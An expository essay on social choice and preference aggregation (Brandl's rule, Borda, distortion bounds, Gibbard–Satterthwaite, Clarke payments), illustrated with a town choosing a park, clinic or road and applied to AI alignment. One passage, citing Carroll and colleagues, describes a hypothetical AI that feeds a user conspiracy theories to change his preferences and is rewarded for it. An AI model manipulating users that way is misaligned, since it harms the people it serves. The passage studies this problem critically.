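Brandl also gives an example in which two experts, Bill and a colleague, advise a decision-maker. The first action leads to a or b, depending on an unknown fact, and the second leads to c for certain. Bill assigns utilities of 0 to a, 1 to b and 0.8 to c, and is 90% sure that the first action leads to b. His colleague assigns 1 to a, 0 to b and 0.9 to c, and is 90% sure that it leads to a. Bill therefore prefers the first action, and his colleague is indifferent. Brandl's rule chooses the second, though it may seem natural to let Bill break the tie. The total utility of c is 1.7, while a and b each total 1, and the first action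 would leave one of the experts with a utility of 0.

Brandl derives the rule from six conditions, two of which matter most. The first requires that when a new member joins a group that is indifferent between two options, the new member's preference breaks the tie, as long as their beliefs agree with the group's on everything relevant to the two options. The second is a weaker form of Arrow's independence. Suppose Alice's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and h, and Bob's are 0, 1 and h. Arrow's condition requires the same group ranking whether h is 0.01 or 0.99, because each person ranks the options the same way in both cases. Brandl's condition lets the group ranking depend on h. It applies only when every option left out of the comparison is exactly as good, for everyone, as some option in it, which keeps the strengths of people's preferences fixed.

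If the council averages the residents' beliefs, the result depends on whether it does so before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a traffic survey produces a result that is nine times as likely if the lorries are coming as if they aren't. Ana's 90% should rise to about 99% and Ben's 10% to 50%, which average 74%. If the council had averaged first, its 50% would have risen to 90%. Equal weights also give a traffic engineer no more say about lorries than anyone else. In the discussion of the AI post, one participant suggests using the best available probabilities and applying the Pareto condition to what people would want if they knew them. This resolves the duel example, but the council would have to find out what informed people would prefer, which is harder than finding out what they prefer now.

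### Rules that people use for others

Arguments from axioms haven't settled which rule is best, so evidence about which rules people find acceptable is useful. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, had 405 students in Zurich make decisions for groups of five online workers. Each student saw how the five workers ranked three ways of dividing up some tasks, then chose one for the group. Abstract symbols stood for the options, so the students couldn't substitute their own opinions of the tasks, and any of their choices might be carried out for real workers.

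In one case, three workers ranked option C first and A last, two ranked A first and C last, and all five ranked B second. A majority vote would choose C, but 61% of the students chose B and 38% chose C. When four of the five workers ranked C first, 29% of the students still chose B. The town is between these two cases because two out of three residents rank the road first and everyone ranks the clinic second.

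Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each student to the rule that best fitted their choices in 17 such cases. Most of the rules give an option 1 point for a first place, s points for a second and 0 for a last. The Borda rule sets s at 0.5. About 62% of the students behaved as if s were higher than that, meaning they cared more about sparing people their last choice than about giving them their first. Fewer than 5% followed majority rule, and 1% or fewer chose the option with the most first places. Only 10.6% fitted any of the rules that pick the majority winner whenever there is one. Samples of the general public in the United States and Sweden gave similar results.

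In the town, the road scores 2 points and the clinic scores 3 × s, so a student would build the clinic only if s were above two-thirds. Someone using the Borda rule would build the road.

The students may have been trying to estimate the sum. If most workers mind dropping from second choice to third more than dropping from first to second, a high s is a good guess at their utilities. Ambuehl and Bernheim tested this by removing from the menu an option that students tended not to choose. The students' choices hardly changed when the rankings still showed that option, but often changed when it was removed from the rankings too. The students seem to have used the extra option to judge how strongly people felt. They also predicted how much pay the workers would demand for their first, second and third choices. These predictions were related to the rules the students used, but only partly explained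 them. In their 2024 revision, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude that ranks also matter to people in their own right.

Other experiments show participants how much each person would get. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, people who divided resources among others rejected the option with the largest total 73.2% of the time, and concern for the worst-off person explained their choices better than a general dislike of unequal amounts. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, participants divided harm between one person and a group. They mostly accepted more total harm to stop one person from being harmed much more than the rest.

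These results are weaker evidence against the sum than they seem. The experimenters specified amounts of money or harm, not utilities. If an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has little, adding up utilities also favours helping the poorest, so a participant who helped the poorest might have been following either rule.

The answers also depend on which position people imagine themselves in. Rawls argued that people who didn't know which position they would occupy would play safe and protect the worst one. Harsanyi argued that they should treat every position as equally likely and maximise their expected utility, which amounts to maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Kameda and colleagues in which people who favoured the worst-off when dividing money among others also tended to choose safe lotteries for themselves,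 while those who favoured the largest total took more risks. Yet according to Ambuehl and Bernheim, experiments that make people choose without knowing their own position tend to produce utilitarian decisions. A council might well get the clinic if it asked outsiders to choose for the town, and might get the park if it asked people who could turn out to be Ana, Ben or Cara.

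## Whose preferences should count, and which of them?

Suppose the council has measured every resident's utilities without error, settled on a common scale and decided to add them up. It still has to choose whom to include in the sum, and which of their preferences to count.

### Friends and enemies

So far, each resident's utility has covered only what they themselves get from a project, but people also care about what others get. Suppose Ben and Cara are close friends, and each values the other's benefit as much as their own. The road is now worth 10 units to each of them instead of 5, and the clinic 6 instead of 3. All three projects now total 20 units. The park has lost its lead because Ben and Cara each count the other's benefit, while nobody else counts Ana's.

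The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of sum in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about a person's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his chances (a personal preference) or because he despises black people (an external one). If external preferences count, someone's chance of getting what they want depends partly on how much other people like or respect them. Dworkin called this double counting and argued that a defensible utilitarianism would ignore external preferences.

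The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out these preferences about other people could just as well be called undercounting, since it ignores part of what some people want. Dworkin later said that "double counting" was only meant to summarise his argument. The argument was that adding up utilities appeals to us because it treats people as equals, and a wish that some people should matter less contradicts that. This is a better reason to exclude contempt than to exclude affection. It is also hard to see why the council should ignore an ascetic who wants less so that others can have more.

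Contempt can change the result. Suppose Ben and Cara aren't friends but both dislike Ana, and each gains 0.3 units for every unit she loses by not getting the park. The totals become 20 for the park, 21.2 for the clinic and 22 for the road, so the road wins because Ben and Cara enjoy Ana's loss. Even mild malice can outweigh the harm to one victim if enough people share it, although the philosopher R. M. Hare thought that cases in which malice tips the balance were too far-fetched to worry about.

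In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, even when they survive full information and careful reasoning. He argues that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. Goodin (1986) points out in *Laundering preferences* that without some such exclusion, a utilitarian can't distinguish the utility of feeding a starving person from that of indulging the same person's sadism.

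The objection to excluding antisocial preferences is that it brings in the analyst's own values. Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. He can reply that this principle concerns what is good for Ben, while the exclusion concerns what others owe Ben. But somebody still has to decide which preferences are antisocial, and Harsanyi put off the search for a clear criterion. *Combining individual preference utility functions* asks how to distinguish wanting higher status from wanting others to have lower status. It also considers dropping every preference about other people, but that would remove the wish that others have basic human rights.

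Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe take the opposite course in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*. They ask people how much they dislike inequality and include the answers in the sum. In their main model, a person loses α units for each unit by which others are ahead of them, and β units for each unit by which they are ahead, averaging over everyone else. Let α be 0.3 and β be 0.2 for everyone in the town, and suppose that equal numbers mean equal welfare:

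| Total utility | Park | Clinic | Road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring inequality | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Counting both dislikes | 10 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| Counting only the dislike of being ahead | 16 | 13 | 9 |

If the council counts both dislikes, the clinic wins. But if it decides that Ben's dislike of being behind Ana is envy and leaves α out, the park wins again. Ben might call the same feeling a sense of injustice, and measuring its strength would not show which description is right.

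Shirali and colleagues show that when the goods can be divided, the share of ordinary welfare a group loses by counting these preferences grows no faster than the strength of the dislike, whatever the group's size. A single person can fare much worse, because the factor by which their benefit shrinks can grow with the number of people.

### Lewd, Prude and one book

Preferences about other people's lives can also conflict with letting people run their own, as Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) calls them Lewd and Prude and gives their rankings:

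| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

A liberal would let Prude and Lewd each decide whether to read the book. Lewd decides between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, and would rather read it. Prude decides between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, and would rather nobody did. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition the group must too. The group therefore ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it.

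Sen proved that any rule that meets the Pareto condition and lets at least two people each settle one choice of their own will produce such cycles for some set of rankings.

If we ignore external preferences, as Dworkin suggested, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. But a council that maximises a weighted sum of their full preferences cannot choose this outcome with any positive weights, because both would rather Prude read it than Lewd.

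Another reply is that people can trade their rights. Lewd could promise not to read the book if Prude promises to read it, and both would prefer the result. A liberal has little reason to object to that bargain if they make it freely, though it may be hard to check that Prude reads the book. But the council isn't entitled to impose the bargain on them just because both would accept it.

### Wants that shrink to fit

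Ben and Cara each value the clinic at 3. Suppose they have never lived near a doctor and have learned to do without one, but would value the clinic at 7 if they had grown up with one. With those values, the clinic's total would be 22, and it would beat the park. Their 3s accurately reflect what they want, but are low partly because they have gone without a doctor.

The philosopher Jon Elster compared such adaptive preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised the same problem about poverty and oppression. A council that satisfies preferences will give the least to the people who have adapted the most, because they have stopped wanting what they can't have.

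Correcting for ignorance may not tell us which of a person's preferences to use. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences shaped by an oppressive or addictive environment aren't more informed or rational than the ones they replaced. Sen and Nussbaum propose judging how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, such as living in good health, whether or not they ask for it.

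Someone then has to choose which abilities matter, so the analyst's values again affect the result. People can also adapt their preferences for good reasons. A person who goes blind may come to value a different life, and a council that dismissed their new preferences as damaged would be treating them badly.

### Ana in ten years

People's preferences also change as they learn, reflect or take up a new way of life. Suppose Ana's utilities of 20, 8 and 0 describe what she would get from each project per year, judged by her present preferences. After five years she would take the park for granted, but she would come to appreciate the clinic or the road if the town built it:

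| Ana's utility per year, judged at the time | Park | Clinic | Road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First five years | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Next five years | 12 | 26 | 30 |
| Ten-year total | 160 | 170 | 150 |

The council should build the park if it goes by Ana's present preferences, the road if it goes by the preferences she will end up with, and the clinic if it adds up her utility over all ten years. Adding up the years also assumes that a unit of utility means the same to Ana now as it will to her later self, which is much like comparing her utility with Ben's.

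The choice is harder when whoever serves people's preferences can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine an AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates each round of them at −100, but after the first round he becomes a believer and rates each at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, ten rounds score −1,000 by his initial preferences and +1,000 by his final ones. By his preferences at the time of each round, they score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

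Two of these three standards therefore reward the system for converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time are closest to the moment-by-moment standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Going by initial preferences would protect Bob only if he starts using the system before he believes the theories. If he already believes them, the system will keep showing them to him. The same standard can also push people into lives they will dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life.

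Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling changing preferences. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. They also point out that the numbers alone can't show whether influence is bad. The same −100 and +100 could describe Bob hating piano lessons at first and later loving them, and many people would be glad that someone had persuaded him.

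### People who can't answer

Every method so far needs someone to answer questions or make choices. Young children can do little of either on matters such as roads and clinics. A parent can answer for a child but may report what they want for the child, or what suits the household, and the child can't correct them.

When some people could answer but don't, the council can sometimes correct for their absence by reweighting the replies it has. Suppose the town again has 3,000 residents, 1,000 each like Ana, Ben and Cara, but only 100 like Ana reply to the survey, compared with 400 of each of the others. Adding up the replies puts the road first, with 4,000 units to the park's 2,000. If the council counts each reply from someone like Ana ten times and each of the others two and a half times, the park wins again. This works only if the 100 people like Ana who replied resemble the 900 who didn't,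 and it would be impossible if none of them had replied.

Future people raise a further problem, because the council's decision can affect how many there are. Suppose the road would bring in one new resident, who would get 12 units from living in the town. The road's total would rise to 22, above the park's 20, but its average would be 5.5 across four people, below the park's 6.67 across three. Harsanyi noted that the sum and the average always rank options the same way when the population is fixed but can rank them differently when it isn't, and he strongly preferred the average. Both depend on what counts as zero. If the new resident would have been just as happy elsewhere, the council may not want to count the 12 units as a gain.

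### Idealise first, then combine

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to handle many of these problems at once. He suggested that a very powerful AI system should start from what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system would act where these idealised wishes agree, and would need more agreement to steer towards a particular future than to rule one out.

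In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters here, he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which Fred himself thinks is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the idea if he hated less. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's idealised wishes. This excludes malice by Fred's own standards rather than the analyst's, so it wouldn't exclude the wishes of a sadist who was content to be one.

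Idealisation also doesn't remove the need to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Even if neither is mistaken, Ana and Ben may disagree because they would use different projects. Yudkowsky says that agreement isn't a matter of majority vote, and that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. To apply this, the system would need a common scale for strength of preference.

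A more basic difficulty is that the result may depend on how the system idealises people's preferences. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. If we taught the hunter-gatherer everything the scientist knows, he might end up with the scientist's wishes, but it isn't clear that those wishes would still be his. Teaching him in a different order, or among different people, might turn him into a different person again.

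Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers choose the starting point and that different starting points may lead to different results. He replies that they needn't get it exactly right, because the system would first work out what procedure people would want and could then replace itself. If people's idealised wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, it would stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing. This precaution is sensible, but it wouldn't catch every failure, because the system could also settle confidently on an answer that depended heavily on its starting point.

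### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to people but not what an AI system should maximise. They think the system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

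They point out that much AI training already works this way. Developers usually ask raters which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy more. Adding up enjoyment can also give the wrong result. Most users might like a system that writes out copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders have a claim even if they are outnumbered, and a negotiated standard could give them a veto.

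Norms also work better when preferences change, because a good assistant wouldn't have to work out which version of a person has the correct utility function. It could help them think through a hard choice without manipulating them or pretending to know which option is best.

But people disagree about norms as well as outcomes, and may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three replies. A system can follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. People who disagree can each have their own system when its use hardly affects anyone else. And agreeing on a few standards should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences against each other.

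The last reply is plausible for minimum standards, such as a ban on helping people attack each other. The other replies help less with decisions like the town's. Ana and Ben can't each have their own project, and predicting what they would agree to requires deciding how informed they are and what happens if talks fail. The result can depend on that fallback, as it can with Nash's product rule. Someone also has to decide who negotiates for the children.

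Norms also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that the usual training methods fix people's judgements when developers collect them, while users and the world keep changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems that adapt as norms change. If those systems also influence the norms, their designers will have to decide which changes to accept, as they would with Bob.

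## How much is lost when people only rank or compare options?

If the council asks the residents only to rank the projects, the road wins under both majority voting and the Borda rule, although the park's total utility is twice the road's on the scale we stipulated.

A different way of counting the rankings wouldn't fix this. Suppose Ana's utilities for the park, clinic and road were 6, 2.4 and 0 instead of 20, 8 and 0. Her ranking would be the same, but the totals would be 6, 8.4 and 10, so the road would be best instead of the park. A rule that uses only rankings has to choose the same project in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

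Most data on people's preferences contain only rankings or comparisons. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012) explain that people find it hard to put precise numbers on options but fairly easy to compare them, and that much everyday behaviour reveals only an ordering. AI developers often have even less information. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note that raters usually compare two answers at a time and that the data typically don't record who made which choice, so each person may effectively contribute a single comparison.

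### The worst case

In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion to measure this loss. A rule's distortion is the highest total utility of any option divided by the total utility of the option the rule chooses, in the worst case over all rankings and all utilities that could have produced them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always chooses an option with the highest total utility.

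If utilities can be any numbers from zero upwards, every rule that picks a single winner without using chance has unlimited distortion. Ana could value the park at 2,000 or 2 million and still rank the options the same way. Choosing at random limits the distortion. If the council draws one of m options out of a hat, the best option has a 1 in m chance, so the expected total utility is at least 1/m of the maximum. Boutilier and colleagues show that without further assumptions, the distortion of any randomised rule must grow in proportion to m.

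Researchers therefore usually assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. In the town, the worst case for the road is when Ana cares only about the park while Ben and Cara value each of the three projects at a third. The park then totals 1.67 and the road 0.67, a ratio of 2.5. The worst-case ratio for the park is 7. The clinic's ratio has no limit because nobody ranks it first, so its total would be 0 if everyone cared only about their favourite.

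The worst case gets much worse with more options. Suppose 80 people rank ten options. Eight of the options are each the favourite of ten people, and the other two, X and Y, are each the second choice of 40. If the rule picks X or Y, the winner may be worth nothing, because everyone may care only about their favourite. If the rule picks one of the eight favourites, its ten supporters may value every option equally, at 0.1 each, and nobody else may value it at all, so its total is 1. Suppose those ten supporters ranked X second. The 40 people who ranked Y second may value Y at 0.5 each, and the winner's supporters add 0.1 each, so Y's total is 21 times the winner's. With 20 options, the same construction makes Y's total 91 times the winner's.

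Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* why distortion can't get much worse than this under plurality rule, which elects the option with the most first places. With m options, at least 1/m of the people must rank the winner first, and each of them must value it at 1/m or more. If there are n people, the winner's total utility is at least n/m², while no option can total more than n. The distortion is therefore at most m², and no rule that picks a single winner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The Borda rule's distortion is unlimited even with normalised utilities, because it can elect an option that nobody ranks first.

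Randomised rules do better here too, but the loss still grows with the number of options. Suppose 100 people are choosing among 100 options, and they form ten groups of ten, each with a different favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of those favourites a chance of 10% or less. If that option's supporters care about nothing else and everyone else is indifferent between all the options, it totals 10.9 and every other option totals 0.9. The lottery's expected total is then at most 1.9, so its distortion is at least 5.7. In general, the distortion grows at least in proportion to √m.

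Boutilier and colleagues came close to this limit. The simpler of their two rules gives an option one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on. Someone who ranks an option k-th can't value it at more than 1/k, since they value each of the k − 1 options above it at least as much. An option's score is therefore at least its total utility. A coin toss then decides whether the winner is drawn with probability proportional to score or with equal probability for every option. An option with a high score wins fairly often, and one with a low score can't be much better than a random pick. In the town, this rule would choose the road 38% of the time, the park 32% and the clinic 30%. These chances are nearly equal, so the rule gives up a lot to protect against an unlikely case.

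Although the Borda rule's worst case is unlimited, Boutilier and colleagues found that it gives the highest expected total utility of any rule if every utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With three options, a person's first, second and third choices are then worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average, so Borda's evenly spaced points are the right estimate.

None of the bounds for normalised utilities says anything about Ana's 20, because normalising assumes away the difference that put the park ahead.

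### Distances instead of utilities

The bounds are much lower if we can treat people and options as points in a common space and measure how bad an option is for a person by the distance between them. Political opinion is the usual example, since voters tend to prefer candidates whose views are close to their own. The rule still uses only rankings, and nobody has to know where the points are. Distortion is now the total distance from everyone to the chosen option, divided by the smallest such total for any option.

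Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Suppose the park and the road are one unit apart. Ana can then lose at most one unit if the town builds the road instead of the park. Ben and Cara prefer the road, so each must be at least half a unit from the park. In the worst case for the road, Ana is at the park and the other two are halfway between. The three people's distances to the road then total 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and their distances to the park total 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, a ratio of 2. If Ana's loss were limited in this way, the total distance to the majority's choice would be at most twice the total distance to the alternative.

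When two people disagree about which of two options is better, the worst-case ratio is 3 whichever option is chosen, as *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) illustrates. Tossing a coin between the two reduces it to 2. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) proved that some rule guarantees a ratio of at most 3 for any number of people and options. For randomised rules, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowers the best known upper bound to 2.1248. Earlier work showed that no randomised rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.1126.

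| Assumption | Best rule that picks one winner | Best randomised rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any utilities from zero upwards | Unlimited | Grows with m |
| Each person's utilities add up to 1 | Grows with m² | Grows with √m |
| Costs are distances in a common space | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Part of this improvement comes from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose the park and the road are 20 units apart, Ana is at the park, and Ben and Cara are between the two, 12.5 units from the park and 7.5 from the road. Each person then prefers one project to the other by the same amount as in our original table. The distances to the road total 35 and those to the park total 25, so the ratio is only 1.4, although the town still loses 10 units by building the road. The ratio is lower because Ben and Cara are far from both projects, which adds a large amount to both totals.

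A group that must decide on each option as it arrives can lose more, because it can't go back to one it has rejected. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that for rules that don't use chance, the best possible bound for three options in a common space rises from 3 to √13, or about 3.6. It also gives a rule that guarantees a bound of about 4.24 for any number of options.

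### Equal win rates, different totals

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, but noisy choices give some information about it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer the gap between one person's utilities for A and B from how often they choose A over B. We might hope to learn a population's average gap in the same way, from the share of all comparisons that an option wins.

That doesn't work, even if everyone is equally consistent. Take two towns of three residents, with β equal to 1 for everybody:

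| | Each resident's chance of choosing the park over the road | Park's win rate | Utility gaps, park minus road | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First town | 99%, 18%, 18% | 45% | 4.60, −1.52, −1.52 | 1.56 |
| Second town | 45%, 45%, 45% | 45% | −0.20, −0.20, −0.20 | −0.60 |

The park is better in the first town and the road is better in the second. If each answer comes from a random resident and nobody records who gave it, we can't distinguish the two towns, however many answers we collect.

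This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. If Ana's gap between the park and the road rises from 6 to 20, her chance of choosing the park rises only from 99.75% to almost exactly 100%. If Ben and Cara each still favor the road by 5, the park's overall win rate rises from 33.7% to 33.8%, while its total utility goes from 4 units below the road's to 10 above it. Even a council that already knew Ben's and Cara's utilities would need more than a million answers to detect the change in win rate reliably. Keeping Ana's answers separate wouldn't help much either, because at a gap of 20 she would choose the road about twice in a billion comparisons.

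*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same problem arises whenever choice probability isn't linear in the utility gap. If each extra unit of utility always added the same amount to the probability, the average probability would reveal the average gap. But probabilities can't exceed 100%, so this can hold only if everyone's gaps are below some limit. Noise can still limit the worst-case loss, and the paper reviews bounds on this loss for AI training methods.

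### Asking for a few numbers

The council could ask each resident for one utility as well as a ranking, such as the utility of their favourite project. It would then learn that the park is worth 20 to Ana and the road is worth 5 each to Ben and Cara. The road could still be worth anything from 0 to 20 to Ana. But the park's total must be at least 20, and no project can total more than 30, so the best project's total is at most 1.5 times the park's, while it could be 3 times the road's.

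According to Anshelevich and colleagues, asking each person one well-chosen question reduces the distortion of the best single-winner rule from the order of m² to the order of m, where m is the number of options. If the number of questions per person grows with log m, the distortion falls to the order of √m. If it grows with (log m)², the distortion stays below a fixed limit however many options there are. Shah describes a later result by Ebadian and Shah in which k questions per person reduce the distortion to roughly the k-th root of the number of options, or of the number of people if that is smaller. With 100 options and at least as many people, and ignoring constant factors, the distortion would be about 100 with one question, 10 with two and 4.6 with three.

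These results hold even if people's utilities don't add up to 1, but they require exact answers on a shared scale, so they assume that someone has already solved the problem of interpersonal comparison. They also assume that people answer honestly, but asking Ana how much she wants the park gives her a reason to exaggerate.

In a common space, people can instead report ratios, such as being twice as far from one option as from another. If the council knew these ratios for every pair of options, it could guarantee a distortion of at most 2 without using chance, or at most √2 if there were only two options.

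### Two comparisons from the same person

Ge and colleagues use only comparisons but assume more about utilities. In their model, each option has numerical features, each person gives every feature a weight, and the person's utility for an option is the weighted sum of its features. Someone comparing two clinics might then be deciding whether two more opening hours are worth an extra mile of travel.

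They prove that one such comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, provided the questions vary from person to person. Each person's answer to a randomly chosen comparison can be drawn as an arrow in the space of features, pointing from the option they reject to the one they prefer. We learn little about a person from one arrow, but the average of their arrows over every possible question would point in the same direction as their weights. Averaging one arrow from each of many people therefore gives the direction of the population's average weights.

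The model rules out the example of the two towns, so that example doesn't contradict this result. The model requires that comparisons be available in every direction and that everyone's list of weights have the same overall length, so nobody can care more in total than anyone else. Fixing the length works much like the equal-variance rule, under which the road won. The method can show how Ana trades opening hours against distance, but not whether she cares four times as much as Ben.

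One comparison per person also can't show how unevenly an option's benefits fall. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one option is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but a council that multiplies utilities would prefer the first. Two comparisons from each person solve this, because they show which preferences go together in the same people. Ge and colleagues prove that two are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. A single comparison is also enough if people can say whether their preference is strong. Two comparisons are easy to collect, but the data must record that both came from the same person.

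### Best of three, and how long people take

Another method is to ask people for their favourite of three options. Suppose half of a population ranks A first, B second and C third, and the other half has the reverse ranking. Every pair of options splits this population evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But when people choose from all three, nobody in this population picks B, whereas a third would if the six rankings were equally common. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Cherapanamjeri and others that best-of-three choices reveal essentially everything about the distribution of utilities that pairwise comparisons leave out, in a model where each person's utilities for different options can be correlated. The proof relies on further assumptions about the form of that distribution.

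The council could also record how long people take to answer. *Time will tell* (2018) assumes that choices are harder, and so slower, when the options are close in utility. Suppose a thousand people choose the park and a thousand choose the road, and we can pair them up so that in each pair the person who chose the park answered faster. If a faster answer always means a larger gap in utility, the park has the higher total utility, whatever the exact relationship between time and utility.

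The exact relationship between response time and strength of preference does matter when a minority feels more strongly. If Ana answers faster than Ben and Cara, the council can infer that her utility gap is larger than either of theirs, but the park is best only if her gap is larger than theirs combined. To check this, the council would need a formula that converts seconds into utility. That formula would have to hold for everyone, but a resident who reads slowly would seem to care less than they do.

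## Will people report their preferences truthfully?

Suppose the council announces that it will add up whatever utilities the residents report. If everyone is honest, the park wins with 20 units and Ben gets nothing. If Ben reports 50 for the road instead of 5, the road's total rises to 55 and he gets his favourite. Ana can reply by reporting 500 for the park, and after that the council can learn very little from the numbers about what anyone wants.

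Limiting everyone to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent people from exaggerating. Honest reports would total 1 for the park, 1.6 for the clinic and 2 for the road. But if Ana raises her score for the clinic from 0.4 to 1, its total becomes 2.2 and it beats the road, so she gets a project worth 8 units to her instead of one worth nothing. More careful questions won't help either, because she knows what she wants and is lying about it.

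### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any voting rules are. The theorem, as Conitzer and Walsh state it in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, covers every rule that picks a single winner from three or more options without using chance, and that accepts any rankings the voters might have. Such a rule must have at least one of these properties:

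- Dictatorial: one particular voter's favourite always wins.
- Imposing: some option can't win, however people vote.
- Manipulable: in some situations, a voter gains by misreporting.

The theorem still applies when people give utilities instead of rankings, because Gibbard's version covers any procedure for reaching a decision, whatever people report.

Relaxing the conditions helps. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since voting for the option you like less can only help it win. It also helps to know something about people's preferences. Since the three residents' preferences fit on a line, the council could ask for everyone's favourite and build the middle one, the road. Ana can't change the result by asking for the clinic. But the result also doesn't depend on how much she wants the park.

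Gibbard proved in 1977 that if a rule uses chance, accepts any rankings and is strategyproof, it must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ranking or allows only two options to ever win. For example, drawing a resident's name from a hat and building that person's favourite is strategyproof.

People might also report truthfully because a successful lie is too hard to find. Conitzer and Walsh describe voting rules for which finding one is computationally intractable in the worst case, including a rule that repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. Finding one is easy under plurality and the Borda rule. With three projects there are only six possible rankings, so Ana could try them all.

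Tactical voting can do harm even when everyone does it. A project that most people like can lose because they all expect it to lose, and the votes then don't show how popular it was. People who know how others will vote also have more influence than those who don't.

### Making Ana pay for the park

In 1971, the economist Edward Clarke found a way to use money to get around the theorem. The council builds the project with the highest reported total, and each resident pays for any loss their report causes the others. Suppose a unit of utility is worth $1 to everyone. Without Ana, the council would build the road, which is worth $10 to Ben and Cara together. Her report changes the decision to the park, which is worth nothing to them, so she pays $10. The park is worth $20 to her, so she still gains $10.

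Ben and Cara pay nothing, because removing either of them wouldn't change the result. *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* calls this the pivotal mechanism, since only people whose reports change the outcome have to pay.

If Ben now reports $50 for the road, he gets it, but Ana and Cara would have gained $20 from the park and gain only $5 from the road. Ben therefore pays the $15 difference for a road worth $5 to him.

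The same reasoning works for any reports. Person i pays

(the others' highest possible total without i) − (the others' total for the chosen project),

using the values the others report. After paying, i is left with their own true value for the chosen project, plus the others' reported value for it, minus an amount that i can't affect. An honest report makes the council maximise exactly that sum, so no lie can do better.

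In *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace the idea to William Vickrey's 1961 auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. They also cite Green and Laffont's proof that reporting truthfully is everyone's best strategy only if each person's payment is Clarke's plus or minus an amount that doesn't depend on that person's own report.

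The payments have serious drawbacks. They measure benefits in money, which favours richer residents. The method also assumes that what people have to pay doesn't change how they value the projects.

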